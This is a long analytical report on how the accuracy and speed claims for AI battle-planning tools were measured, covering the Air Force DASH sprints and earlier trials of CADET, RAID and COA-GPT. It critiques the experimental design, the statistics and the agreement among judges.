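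The participants also need suitable experience. Most of those in DASH 3 had trained for air operations, but the problems also covered space, cyber and naval matters. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the DASH team, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under stress for realism. That is a reasonable way to test how an ordinary crew copes with an unfamiliar crisis, but it cannot show how the software compares with a team that includes the right specialists. Comparisons in other fields face the same difficulty. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites an argument by the psychologist Chaz Firestone that performance on a task may not reflect underlying competence if humans and machines perform it under different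 conditions.

The order of the sessions matters when the same people work both with and without the software. In DASH 1, the first experiment of 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals. Some of the improvement could have come from practice.

Suppose a crew takes 16 minutes on its first attempt without the tool, practice saves four minutes on the second attempt, and the tool also saves four. A crew that works unaided first takes 16 minutes, then 8 with the tool, so the tool appears to halve the time. In a counterbalanced trial, half the crews use the tool first. They take 12 minutes with it, then 12 without it. The averages for both groups together are 14 minutes unaided and 10 with the tool, and the difference is the four minutes the tool actually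 saves. Nuutinen and Leskelä call this a crossover design and list it among the important features of such experiments, along with random assignment and practice rounds. They also cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 expert participants. Most of the studies they reviewed had 2 to 16, and they found no explanation in any of them for how the number was chosen.

### The best of several tools against the average human

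The 97% in DASH 3 is the score of the best tool in a trial with seven software teams, while the 48% is for the human planners as a group. Choosing the best tool after seeing the scores favors the machines in this comparison, even if all the tools are equally good.

Suppose seven tools and the humans all have a true viability rate of 70%, and the judges grade 20 COAs from each tool. By chance alone, the highest of the seven scores will average about 83%. A report that compares the best tool with the average human will then show a lead of about 13 points, even though the tools are no better than the humans.

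Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in DASH 3. If all seven tools had a true rate of 48% and each submitted 20 COAs, the best would score about 63% on average, well short of 97%. But the comparison is still uneven, because the best human crew may also have scored far above 48%. An air force choosing a product has good reason to care about the best tool, but evaluators would have to test that tool again on new scenarios to learn how good it is. They could then compare it with the best crew, or compare the average tool with the average crew.

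Reporting rules may allow a study to compare the best AI tool with the mean human score without justifying the choice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a justification only when the human figure is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's, although the standard wasn't written for contests between several tools.

### Three measures of speed

Speed can mean the time until the first option appears, the number of options per minute, or the time needed to produce a checked plan that a force can execute. Software can be hundreds of times faster than a human staff on one measure and barely faster on another.

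Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in DASH 2 the software produced ten COAs in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. The software therefore produced 1.25 COAs a second and the staff one every 5.3 minutes, a 400-fold difference. The software finished its whole batch 120 times faster. Neither ratio includes the time needed to check the software's COAs, some of which were not viable. If an officer needed three minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take half an hour and checking only three would take nine minutes. Either way, the 400-fold lead would shrink to less than twofold, assuming the staff had checked its own COAs within its 16 minutes.

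In the CADET trial, the size of the software's speed advantage depended on how it was measured. The program ran for less than two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing and editing each plan. Kott and colleagues had no records of how long the human staffs took, so they relied on people familiar with similar exercises, who estimated that four or five officers would have worked for three or four hours. By those estimates, the software was about 100 times faster on running time alone. With the officer's review included, the finished plan was ready about ten times sooner and took about one-fortieth of the human labour. None of these figures includes the time needed to enter the commander's sketch.

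Officers in the May 2026 MASH experiment counted completed work, which is closer to what a commander needs. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, then completed five or six with the tool. This is one officer's account of an improvement over a week, so practice may again explain part of it. The Air Force was still analysing the data.

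Generating COAs faster may also save little time overall. In the Air Force's model, it is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would last a little over four hours, and cutting COA generation to one minute would save 7% of that.

### How far judges agree

All the methods that rely on expert opinion assume that another expert would have reached much the same verdict. Evaluators can test this by having two judges grade the same plans independently. Here is an invented result for 20 COAs:

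| | Judge B: viable | Judge B: not viable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: viable | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Judge A: not viable | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The judges agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. But both pass most of what they see, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. The chance that both pass a COA is 0.75 × 0.75, and the chance that both fail it is 0.25 × 0.25. Together these give an expected agreement of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judges exceed that:

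κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the judges agreed 70% of the time and chance agreement was 62.5%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2. If each judge had passed only half the courses of action (COAs), chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 70% would give a kappa of 0.4.

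Each judge in the table would report that 75% of the COAs were viable, but they disagree about which ones. Only 12 COAs (60%) pass if both judges must approve, while 18 (90%) pass if one approval is enough. The rule for combining the two verdicts can therefore move the score by 30 points, so a ten-point lead for one planner over another means little.

Agreement among real planners can be modest. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked four qualified planners to grade the same 190 checklist verdicts. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 between pairs. They split evenly on 26 of the verdicts. These were single pass/fail items written to be easy to grade, and a verdict on a whole COA probably leaves more room for disagreement.

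The study also compared the planners' majority judgments with those of the language model that grades MA-Bench. They agreed 92% of the time on minor items (kappa 0.83) and 64% of the time on the most dangerous kind of wrong move (kappa only 0.21). In their notes, the graders attributed the lower agreement on wrong moves to confusing wording, since a "pass" on those items meant that the plan contained the mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that disagreement among the experts limits how well anyone can validate an automated judge against them.

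Disagreement between judges also limits claims about planners. Two judges who each make a random mistake on one plan in five will agree 68% of the time, about as often as the pair in the table. These judges would give a planner whose COAs were all sound a score of only 80%. If 90% of a program's COAs were sound and 50% of the humans' were, the program would score 74% and the humans 50%, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 24. A score of 97% therefore requires judges who almost never reject a sound plan, either because their criteria were clear or because they were lenient. Random mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller, but judges who know which plans came from the software and favour one side can create a difference where none exists. Adding more judges with the same preference won't remove it.

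## What did the Air Force's DASH experiments find?

The US Air Force has run its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments since April 2025. In each two-week sprint, software teams build tools for a battle management decision, and battle managers try them in a simulated air war. Officials rated the software in the first two sprints about as accurate as the people. In the third, the best tool's courses of action (COAs) were viable about twice as often as the humans'.

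The 805th Combat Training Squadron, an Air Force laboratory for command and control also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosts the sprints in Las Vegas. Each begins with a baseline run, in which a crew works through a scenario with its home-station tools. The developers watch, write their software, try it in practice runs and revise it in response to the operators' comments. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron during the 2025 sprints, told DefenseScoop that the results could prove "that the process was better", not that one vendor was better than another. That aim may explain why the Air Force withheld the companies' names and published almost no scores for individual tools.

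| Sprint | Decision | Software teams | Operators | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable | 5 | US and Canadian | Machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon or unit to use | 7 | US | Error rates similar to humans'; one vendor about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What else the chosen weapon or unit needs | 7 | US, Canadian and British | Best tool 97% viable; humans 48% |
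| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 7 | US Air Force and Space Force | None |
| DASH, reported September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | US Air Force and Space Force | None |

Where the table gives a number of software teams, it includes one team of the squadron's own coders.

### DASH 1: seven times faster

The DASH 1 tools recommended actions, such as striking a target or rescuing someone, that respected the rules of engagement and the time available.

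*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes initial results from Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the Advanced Battle Management System team. With the tools, the crew's average decision time fell by a factor of seven. The software responded to more than twice as many situations as the unaided humans and produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon described the software's errors as "on par with human error".

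The crew used the tools second, so practice probably explains some of the gain, but its effect would have to be very large to explain all of it. If practice alone would have halved the decision time, the tools still made the crew three and a half times faster. The second scenario may also have been easier. Breaking Defense called it similar but not identical to the first, and neither that report nor Henley's describes any attempt to match the two for difficulty.

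"On par" could mean the same error rate or the same number of errors. Suppose the humans gave 16 valid answers and four wrong ones, and the software gave 48 valid answers. At the same error rate, the software also gave 12 wrong answers, which somebody had to find. With the same number of errors, it gave only four wrong answers out of 52, which would make it much more accurate than the crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team by the time of DASH 2, spoke of error rates in describing that sprint. If Cannon also meant error rates, the DASH 1 software produced about three times as many wrong answers as the humans, along with three times as many valid ones.

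### DASH 2: the 400-fold figure

DASH 2 moved on to choosing the best weapon or unit for a target the crew had already identified. A Department of War photograph of the event is dated 29 July 2025. The scenario was a raid, in which aircraft fly into enemy territory, bomb or shoot down their targets and leave.

DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of the event and described it in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When a tasking arrived, the software gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons and units, often with reasons for the ranking. Senior Airman Besner Carranza said the whole process took his crew about ten minutes in the baseline run.

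Some choices involved more than one item from the list. Captain Steven Mohan, another battle manager, gave the example of a task that needs weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. The options also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said his mind automatically went to a reconnaissance aircraft for jobs that a satellite might do without endangering a crew. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. A tool that lists every option has an advantage over people in that position, even if it is no better at weighing the options they know.

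The best-known speed figure is a 400-fold ratio, which Breaking Defense calculated from an example Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. In his example, the software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes.

Claude also said that not all of the software's plans were viable. Removing the bad ones makes little difference to the ratio. If only seven of the ten COAs were viable and all three of the humans' were, the software would still have produced viable plans 280 times as fast. A more serious problem is that the ratio leaves out the time somebody needs to find out which seven are viable.

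Ohlund gave DefenseScoop quite different figures for the same sprint, saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that each recommendation took less than ten seconds, which agrees with Claude's figure of eight. But if the humans took 16 minutes, a 16-fold speedup would mean the machines took one minute.

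One possible explanation is that Ohlund's figure covers people and software together. Henley reports that the final demonstrations compared humans alone with humans using the tools. A battle manager who waits eight seconds for a list and spends 52 seconds choosing from it would take one minute, which is 16 times faster than a crew that takes 16 minutes. This is a guess, since Ohlund credited the speed to the machines.

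The quantities are also hard to reconcile. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At Claude's rate of three COAs every 16 minutes, a human staff would produce about 11 in an hour, so the software would have produced more than 500 times as many, rather than 30 times. Claude and Ohlund were probably counting different things, perhaps complete plans and single pairings of weapon and target. The 400-fold figure is a news outlet's calculation from one general's example and doesn't appear in the Air Force's own summaries of the sprint.

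Ohlund said that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error". A single correction was projected to raise the accuracy of one vendor's recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The vendor would have to test the corrected tool on new problems to confirm this, because a correction that suits one set of problems may not suit another.

The 70% figure also covers all of that vendor's recommendations, but a battle manager will read only the top few. The Air Force has not published how often the first-ranked option was valid. The rate among the top options could be well below 70% if the fault made a bad type of option look attractive, or well above it if the ranking pushed doubtful options to the bottom.

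Some of the trouble came from the data. Mohan said that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Companies struggled to combine data sources into a common format. One told DefenseScoop that the government would get better solutions if it released its data when it invited bids. Claude described the errors as subtle and thought two weeks was too short to build in all the necessary checks.

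### DASH 3: the best tool against the humans

DASH 3 took place in September 2025. An official photograph in *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Nesbitt, 2025) shows teams testing software on 24 September. SIGNAL Media dates the same experiment to December, possibly because the photograph went online on 18 December. The official account appeared on 5 January 2026, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *711th human performance wing*, a page of news about one of the units involved.

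The tools had to generate complete courses of action (COAs) for problems such as planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft from a damaged base, investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal, and protecting a Navy vessel that had lost power.

In the Air Force's official account, Ohlund said the software generated COAs in under a minute and was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, while the humans typically took around 19 minutes. In the common paraphrase of his remarks, 97% of the best tool's COAs were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the humans' COAs.

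The two speed figures don't quite match. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, while an answer in under a minute is a cut of about 95% or more. By either figure, the fastest software was at least ten times as fast as the humans, not counting any time spent checking its work.

Ohlund himself described the main caveats to Breaking Defense. The operators faced unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress and had only one hour. They normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but DASH 3 gave them unclassified approximations. An experienced battle manager who knew what a real jammer could do may therefore have had to ignore that knowledge and remember a different number from the briefing.

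The inclusion of junior participants is a weaker caveat, because Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that both younger and senior people rotated through the operator positions. The humans' 48% therefore reflects a crew of mixed experience rather than one made up of beginners or hand-picked specialists.

Breaking Defense pointed out that the problems and the data were new to the software as well. But the software had engineers to prepare it, and the one-minute figure leaves out the time the company behind the 97% tool spent reformatting the whole briefing package. A tool that saves 18 minutes on each COA has to produce more than three COAs to make up for one hour of preparation. This works well if the company can prepare the data in peacetime and the air force can use it for months, but poorly if every crisis brings a new package in a new format.

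### How reliable is the 97%?

The Air Force has not published the number of COAs in DASH 3, but the percentages imply a minimum. If 97% and 48% are simple shares of COAs, rounded to the nearest whole number, the best tool must have submitted at least 29, because one failure in 28 rounds to 96%. The humans must have produced at least 21, because no smaller total gives 48%. At 19 minutes each, 21 COAs would have taken a single crew more than six hours, so several crews or sessions probably contributed.

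If the judges passed 29 of the best tool's 30 COAs, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 83% to 99%. For 10 viable human COAs out of 21, it runs from about 28% to 68%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the tool and the humans, even with samples this small.

The calculation treats each COA as an independent trial, which probably overstates the strength of the evidence. Thirty COAs might all address the same three problems. If the tool happened to suit those three, it would score well on all thirty COAs, but the score would not reliably predict its performance on a fourth problem. Human results may not be independent either, because an operator who misremembers a missile's range will repeat the mistake in every plan that uses the missile.

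The other tools' scores are also missing. The best of the seven tools scored 97%, so the average for all seven could mathematically be anything from 14% to 97%. DASH 3 is evidence that one well-prepared tool beat the human crews on these problems. Without the other six scores, we can't tell whether an air force could expect the same from a typical product.

In DASH 1 and DASH 2, officials rated the software about as accurate as people, but two months later one tool was twice as accurate. The software may have improved, and building COAs may suit computers better than choosing weapons does. But the unfamiliar problems and substitute data probably account for part of the difference by lowering the humans' score. If better conditions had halved the humans' failures, from 52% to 26%, they would have scored 74%, still well below the best tool but possibly above the average one.

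The 97% figure is also not evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes about the weather. Finney told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the tools had made some wrong decisions because the Air Force had not given them weather variables, which a human would consider automatically. DASH 3 didn't fully solve this, because exercise staff announced the weather effects by hand, a method called "white carding".

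Once an airfield's closure is announced, a tool can drop it from its list without any information about storms. But Claude described DASH 2 plans that failed to include the right sensor for the weather. To avoid that error, a tool has to relate the weather to what each sensor can see. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, though he also described it as something for the crew to discuss and work through. Ohlund said in the official account that weather was not a primary focus.

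Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations. The official account defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would include any COA that failed because of a software mistake, so he presumably meant something narrower, such as invented aircraft or bases. Breaking Defense notes that giving an AI model a fixed set of data that people have checked is a well-established way to reduce such inventions. However, a plan built from correct data may still not work.

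The Air Force also hasn't published a viability score for COAs that operators finished with the software's help, although human-machine teaming is the stated purpose of the series. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", said the AI gave operators a starting point. The human-machine team could have done better than the software alone if operators repaired weak plans, or worse if they rejected sound plans or introduced mistakes.

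These gaps matter because people now use the DASH 3 figures to argue about the size of military headquarters. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* cites the 97% and 48% figures before arguing that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, and it proposes testing the idea with a pilot at one headquarters. It cautions that the vendor prepared the data and that the sprint was short, but neither caveat concerns the conditions under which the humans worked. A pilot would be a sensible test, because the DASH 3 operators were solving battle management problems against the clock, while much of a headquarters staff's work is deliberate planning.

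### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026 the Air Force held a Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH, which joined the three decisions from the 2025 sprints into one sequence. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports that each simulation combined services from three teams. A program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

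Joining services in sequence makes overall accuracy harder to achieve. If three services are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors that later services don't correct, the whole sequence is right only 73% of the time. To reach 97% overall, each service would have to be right about 99% of the time. MASH was the first sprint that could have measured this effect, but the Air Force has published no accuracy figures from it.

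In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of COAs during the second week. The operators acted as expert evaluators, while the developers sat directly behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool, but it makes the evaluators less independent. By the second week, they had more practice and were judging software they had helped to shape.

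MASH's shared user interface could make later comparisons fairer. Frost said that operators saw the same interface whichever vendor's software was running behind it. No vendor gained an advantage from a polished display, and an evaluator would have fewer clues about whose tool had produced a COA. The shared interface could also hide whether a COA came from a tool or a human crew, if the organisers entered the human plans in the same format.

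The published evidence on speed from MASH is Captain Adam Sochia's estimate that five or six taskings can be completed in the time of one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends resembled the previous results. He also compared the air battle manager's job to a staff officer's, because a battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but must prepare the information and options for a general who does. As the sprints include more of this preparation, their results will be more relevant to staff work than those of DASH 1 or DASH 2.

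In a further DASH sprint, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle. Software measured how crews carried out each step, both in the baseline runs and with the vendors' tools, and showed the results to operators and developers at once. The September 2026 account doesn't include those measurements or any figures for speed or viability. No results from a later sprint appear to be public.

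Ohlund said that this sprint focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what an opponent does, and that the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are more realistic, but they make "percent viable" a less useful score. Two plans for a raid might both be viable even if one burns twice as much fuel and the other puts twice as many aircraft within range of enemy missiles, so the score wouldn't help a commander choose between them.

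The data to answer some of these questions may already exist. The 711th Human Performance Wing, the part of the Air Force Research Laboratory that studies how people perform military work, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. It also provided scientific analysis for the latest sprint. The wing does not appear to have published a technical paper on any of the experiments, so outside researchers cannot yet compare the results by crew, tool or problem.

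## Do earlier experiments and simulations agree?

Like the DASH experiments, earlier trials found that software saves planners a great deal of time, but they offer little evidence that its plans are better. In a blind test in the early 2000s, officers gave similar grades to plans from CADET and plans from human staffs. An Army trial at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, also found the quality comparable. RAID, a DARPA program for urban combat, did slightly better than a four-person staff, and in a computer game COA-GPT did slightly worse than one human expert. All four trials were small, and in most of them people did some of the software side's planning.

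### The CADET blind test

To compare CADET with human staffs, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from recent Army exercises, each with different terrain, forces and enemies. For each attack, they had the sketch the staff started from and the synchronization matrix it wrote by hand. CADET expanded the same sketches, and a retired officer edited the results. The researchers then prepared all ten plans in two styles, one that looked human and one that looked machine-made, for a total of 20 packages.

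The nine judges were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels from the Army and Marines, most of them still serving. Each graded four packages. The researchers assigned these at random but never gave a judge two from the same scenario, so no judge could compare two plans for the same battle. Judges gave each package one grade for correctness and feasibility, one for completeness and thoroughness, and one for how the plan compared with current Army practice. In the instructions, a 5 meant typical quality.

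CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the humans' 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. Kott and colleagues found the difference statistically insignificant and concluded that CADET saved time "without loss of quality".

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Nine judges with four packages each produce 36 gradings, or about 18 for each side. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

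2 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 points either side of the observed difference. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a human lead of 1.5 points to a CADET lead of 1.1. If the human plans really were one point better, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 123 gradings a side, or 62 judges with four packages each.

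Counting each judge's three grades separately would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because one officer's three grades for the same plan are not independent. The gradings also cover only ten plans, five from each planner, and judges sometimes disagreed sharply about the same plan.

Both averages are below 5, the grade for typical work. The exercise staffs may have produced weaker plans than the judges normally saw, or the judges may have marked harshly because they had only the paperwork. Kott and colleagues suspect that a synchronization matrix is useful shorthand for the officer who wrote it but explains the reasoning poorly to anyone else. In either case, matching these human plans doesn't show that a planner can match a good staff.

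The style of the plans may have mattered more than who wrote them. Kott and colleagues give the average grade for two of the four groups of plans, and the other two follow approximately from the overall averages and the published range:

| Planner | Human-looking style | Machine-looking style |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 |
| CADET with an officer's edits | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

Tidying the human plans seems to have raised their grades by about a point without changing their content. Among undisguised plans, CADET led by 4.4 to 3.9, but it also had the advantage of a tidier style. When both planners' work looked machine-made, the humans led by about 0.6. Each group received only about nine gradings, so any of these gaps could be due to chance.

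The judges' comments are another reason for caution. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, report that the judges never thought CADET paid too little attention to the enemy. Its plans seemed to anticipate and counter enemy actions several moves ahead. Kott and Ownby call this foresight "largely an illusion", because CADET works backwards from the key events in the human's sketch and doesn't look ahead. It also doesn't consider deception. A judge reading the finished matrix sees preparations for an enemy attack but can't tell whether the planner considered any other attack.

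Officers would also find it hard to catch a wrong casualty estimate, since CADET's developers had adjusted its loss formula to match what officers expected. However, CADET checks for three errors that Ground and colleagues list as common in manual planning: leaving resources unused, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving a unit more work than it can do. If its plans were no better overall, they may have been weaker in other respects, but the published averages don't separate the kinds of fault.

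A human staff supplied the concept for each CADET plan, so the test covers only the step from concept to detailed plan. In a few cases the original written concept was missing, and the researchers reconstructed it partly from the human staff's finished matrix. CADET may therefore have received some of the staff's detailed planning along with the concept.

The retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2% to 3% of the entries in each matrix. This is light editing, but in a plan with 500 entries it could mean 15 corrections, and one of them might decide whether the plan works. In the bridge plan, for example, changing the missile teams' arrival from 4:40 to 4:00 would alter only one entry. The judges never graded CADET's unedited output, so their grades apply to a human-machine team. In CADET's favour, the developers did not adapt its rules to the five scenarios.

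The claim about effort is stronger, though Kott and colleagues overstate it. They estimate 16 person-hours by hand and 0.4 with CADET, a ratio of 40, but describe it as "almost two orders of magnitude", which would be close to 100. They did not count the time spent entering the sketch because they expected future headquarters to receive it digitally. If an officer had to spend an hour entering it, the ratio would fall to about 11. That would still be a large saving, and only a very large error in the 16-hour estimate would eliminate it.

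### The Fort Leavenworth trial

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes in detail a trial in which an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth watched officers plan with and without CADET, whereas the blind test compared finished documents. The laboratory connected CADET to a program for drawing sketches and a tool for writing the statements that accompany them. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, spent four hours learning the software. The researchers then divided them into two teams of four with roughly equal tactical and technical skills.

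On the second day, both teams received the same order from a simulated higher headquarters. Each had to produce three COA sketches with written statements, and a synchronization matrix for the one it preferred. One team worked by hand and the other used the software. On the third day, the teams swapped methods and planned a similar operation. They had no time limit, but observers recorded how long they took.

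Kott and colleagues describe two teams of eight officers, while Rasch and colleagues describe eight officers in all. Rasch and colleagues are probably correct, because their account is earlier and more detailed, and they explain how they divided the eight.

According to Kott and colleagues, the two methods produced plans of comparable quality, and the team with the software finished much faster, but their summary gives no times or grades. Having the teams exchange roles was sensible, because it stops a stronger team or an easier second scenario from favouring one method throughout. But the trial produced only two sets of plans with the software and two without, too few to show how much plans by the same team vary when the method stays the same. Rasch and colleagues say that they cannot claim statistical relevance, and that the team that began by hand may have forgotten some of its training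 by the time it used the software.

The software was also at a disadvantage because it was a rough prototype. Most of the training dealt with workarounds, such as how to pass files between programs and avoid crashes. A finished product might have saved more time.

Rasch and colleagues wanted to know whether such tools would make officers plan by the book and become predictable to the enemy. They write that the experiment "dispelled concerns" about harm to the creative side of command. Eight officers over two days cannot settle that question, and CADET wasn't designed to do the creative part. The officers invented their own COAs, and the software filled in the detail. Newer tools, including COA-GPT and those in DASH 3, propose the COA itself. An officer who chooses from a machine's list may well become more predictable than one who sketches their own.

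### RAID against a live enemy

Neither CADET trial included a clever enemy, but DARPA's tests of RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) did. RAID predicts what the enemy will do over the next 30 minutes of an urban battle and recommends moves for the friendly side. The commander uses it during the fight, so it is closer to battle management than to deliberate staff planning.

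*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005. A commander fought each simulated battle twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of two operations experts and two intelligence experts. The friendly force had 18 four-man teams and five Stryker wheeled armoured vehicles. It faced 20 three-man teams of insurgents in one square kilometre of a city. The missions included defending buildings, rescuing a downed aircrew and withdrawing to a rally point. Each battle lasted about two hours and paused every 15 minutes for new predictions.

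Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could move their teams wherever they liked. They didn't know whether the commander was using RAID or the staff, and when the researchers asked them afterwards, they could not tell. The two runs in each pair were several days apart, and RAID went first in some pairs and second in others. The researchers discarded a few pairs in which something had compromised the comparison.

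Commanders with RAID had a higher average score and won 11 of the 18 pairs. The wins alone don't show that RAID was better, because if RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win 11 or more about 24% of the time. RAID also predicted enemy positions more accurately than the staff. Ownby and Kott report statistically significant evidence that its predictions were at least as accurate and effective as the staff's.

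This was a better design than that of the CADET trials because the same commander fought both halves of each pair, the enemy was free to adapt, and the outcome depended on the battle rather than on how a document looked. The human side was not artificially weak, since a commander at this level would not normally have a staff of four experts during a fight. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) reports that the RAID experiments took place in a comfortable conference room, with no attempt to reproduce the stress of battle. The DASH 3 organisers, by contrast, deliberately put their operators under stress.

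But in these first experiments, both sides had complete and accurate information about the position, strength and movement of every unit. Such information suits a computer, which can examine many possible moves from a known position. It also removed much of an intelligence officer's job, which is to work out the enemy's position from reports that are late, incomplete or wrong. And it left little for RAID's deception-detection module to detect, since the insurgents could feint but could not hide. Ownby and Kott write that they used perfect information partly to keep the problem manageable for immature technology, and that later phases would start with about a quarter of that information. The 2005 result is good evidence that software can help predict a live opponent's moves when it has complete information about both sides' units.

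### COA-GPT against a human expert

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in StarCraft II. They generated five courses of action with each version of the program and simulated each one ten times, for a total of 50 battles per version. The best version averaged 3.4% below the human expert.

The 50 battles provide less evidence than their number suggests. Goecks and Waytowich note that the game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one COA produce much the same battle. The spread in the results comes mainly from differences between COAs, and there were only five per version. The human baseline comes from one expert who played 15 times, so it doesn't show how much experts differ. All the battles took place in one scenario.

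Even without human comments, the version of COA-GPT that read only text had a higher average score than all the earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The version that also received a map image did no better than those programs until a human commented on its plans. Average scores rose with each round of comments, which contained real tactical ideas. As with CADET, the best results came from a person and a program working together.

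COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the earlier programs or the human expert. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this may be because it could give each unit only one order. A staff officer's plan would also suffer if nobody could adjust it once fighting began. The extra losses are therefore a reason not to execute such a plan without supervision, but they are not clear evidence of poor planning.

The human expert had the fewest friendly losses and destroyed the most enemy units, but COA-GPT came within 3.4% of the expert's score. Apart from losses on both sides, the score depended only on bridge crossings and retreats, so COA-GPT must have scored better than the expert on those unless the differences in losses were tiny. A commander who cared more about soldiers than bridge crossings would see a wider gap between the expert and COA-GPT than the total scores imply.

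In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this kind of scoring with the "body count" of the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and the totals did not measure how determined the enemy was to keep fighting. Gallitelli argues that COA-GPT's score could favour a plan that kills many enemies over an encirclement that avoids most of the fighting. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the human expert's score too, so the human's real lead could be larger or smaller than 3.4%.

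No later simulator trial appears to have compared a newer language model's COAs with those of a group of human planners. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but that its effect on human thinking and decisions remains unexplored. Today's models are much more capable than those of 2023, so COA-GPT's score is weak evidence of how they would perform. They might easily beat the human expert in the same scenario, but it would still be unclear how much a win in StarCraft II shows about real military planning.

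### From the simulator to the field

A simulator calculates what would happen if its assumptions were true. A plan can win because it is good or because the assumptions happened to favour it, and rerunning the simulation with the same assumptions cannot show which.

Suppose the missile teams in the upstream crossing reach their blocking position at 4:00 and the enemy reserve reaches it at 4:30. In a simulator with fixed travel times, the teams arrive first in every run. Real travel times vary because boats run aground and columns take wrong turns. If the arrival times are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 20 minutes for the teams and 15 for the reserve, the 30-minute margin has a standard deviation of 25 minutes and the reserve arrives first about 12% of the time. If the simulator also left out 15 minutes for loading the boats, that rises to about 27%.

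Adding random delays would deal with the first problem but not the second, because no number of runs will reveal a loading time that nobody entered. Similarly, neither a simulator nor an optimiser can detect that a weapon's kill probability is too high. Gallitelli cites a finding from naval history that firepower in battle falls short of what peacetime tests and exercises led people to expect.

The enemy's behaviour is harder to get right than any of these numbers. COA-GPT faced mostly stationary opponents and received the exact location of each one. A program can score well in those conditions with a plan that would fail against an enemy who moves the artillery during the night. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge this and propose opponents with their own intentions and strategies. In 2005, RAID faced that kind of opposition from people playing insurgents, but each pair of battles occupied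 five wargamers for about four hours. A program can run thousands of games against a scripted enemy, so researchers who want large samples have a strong incentive to use that weaker opponent.

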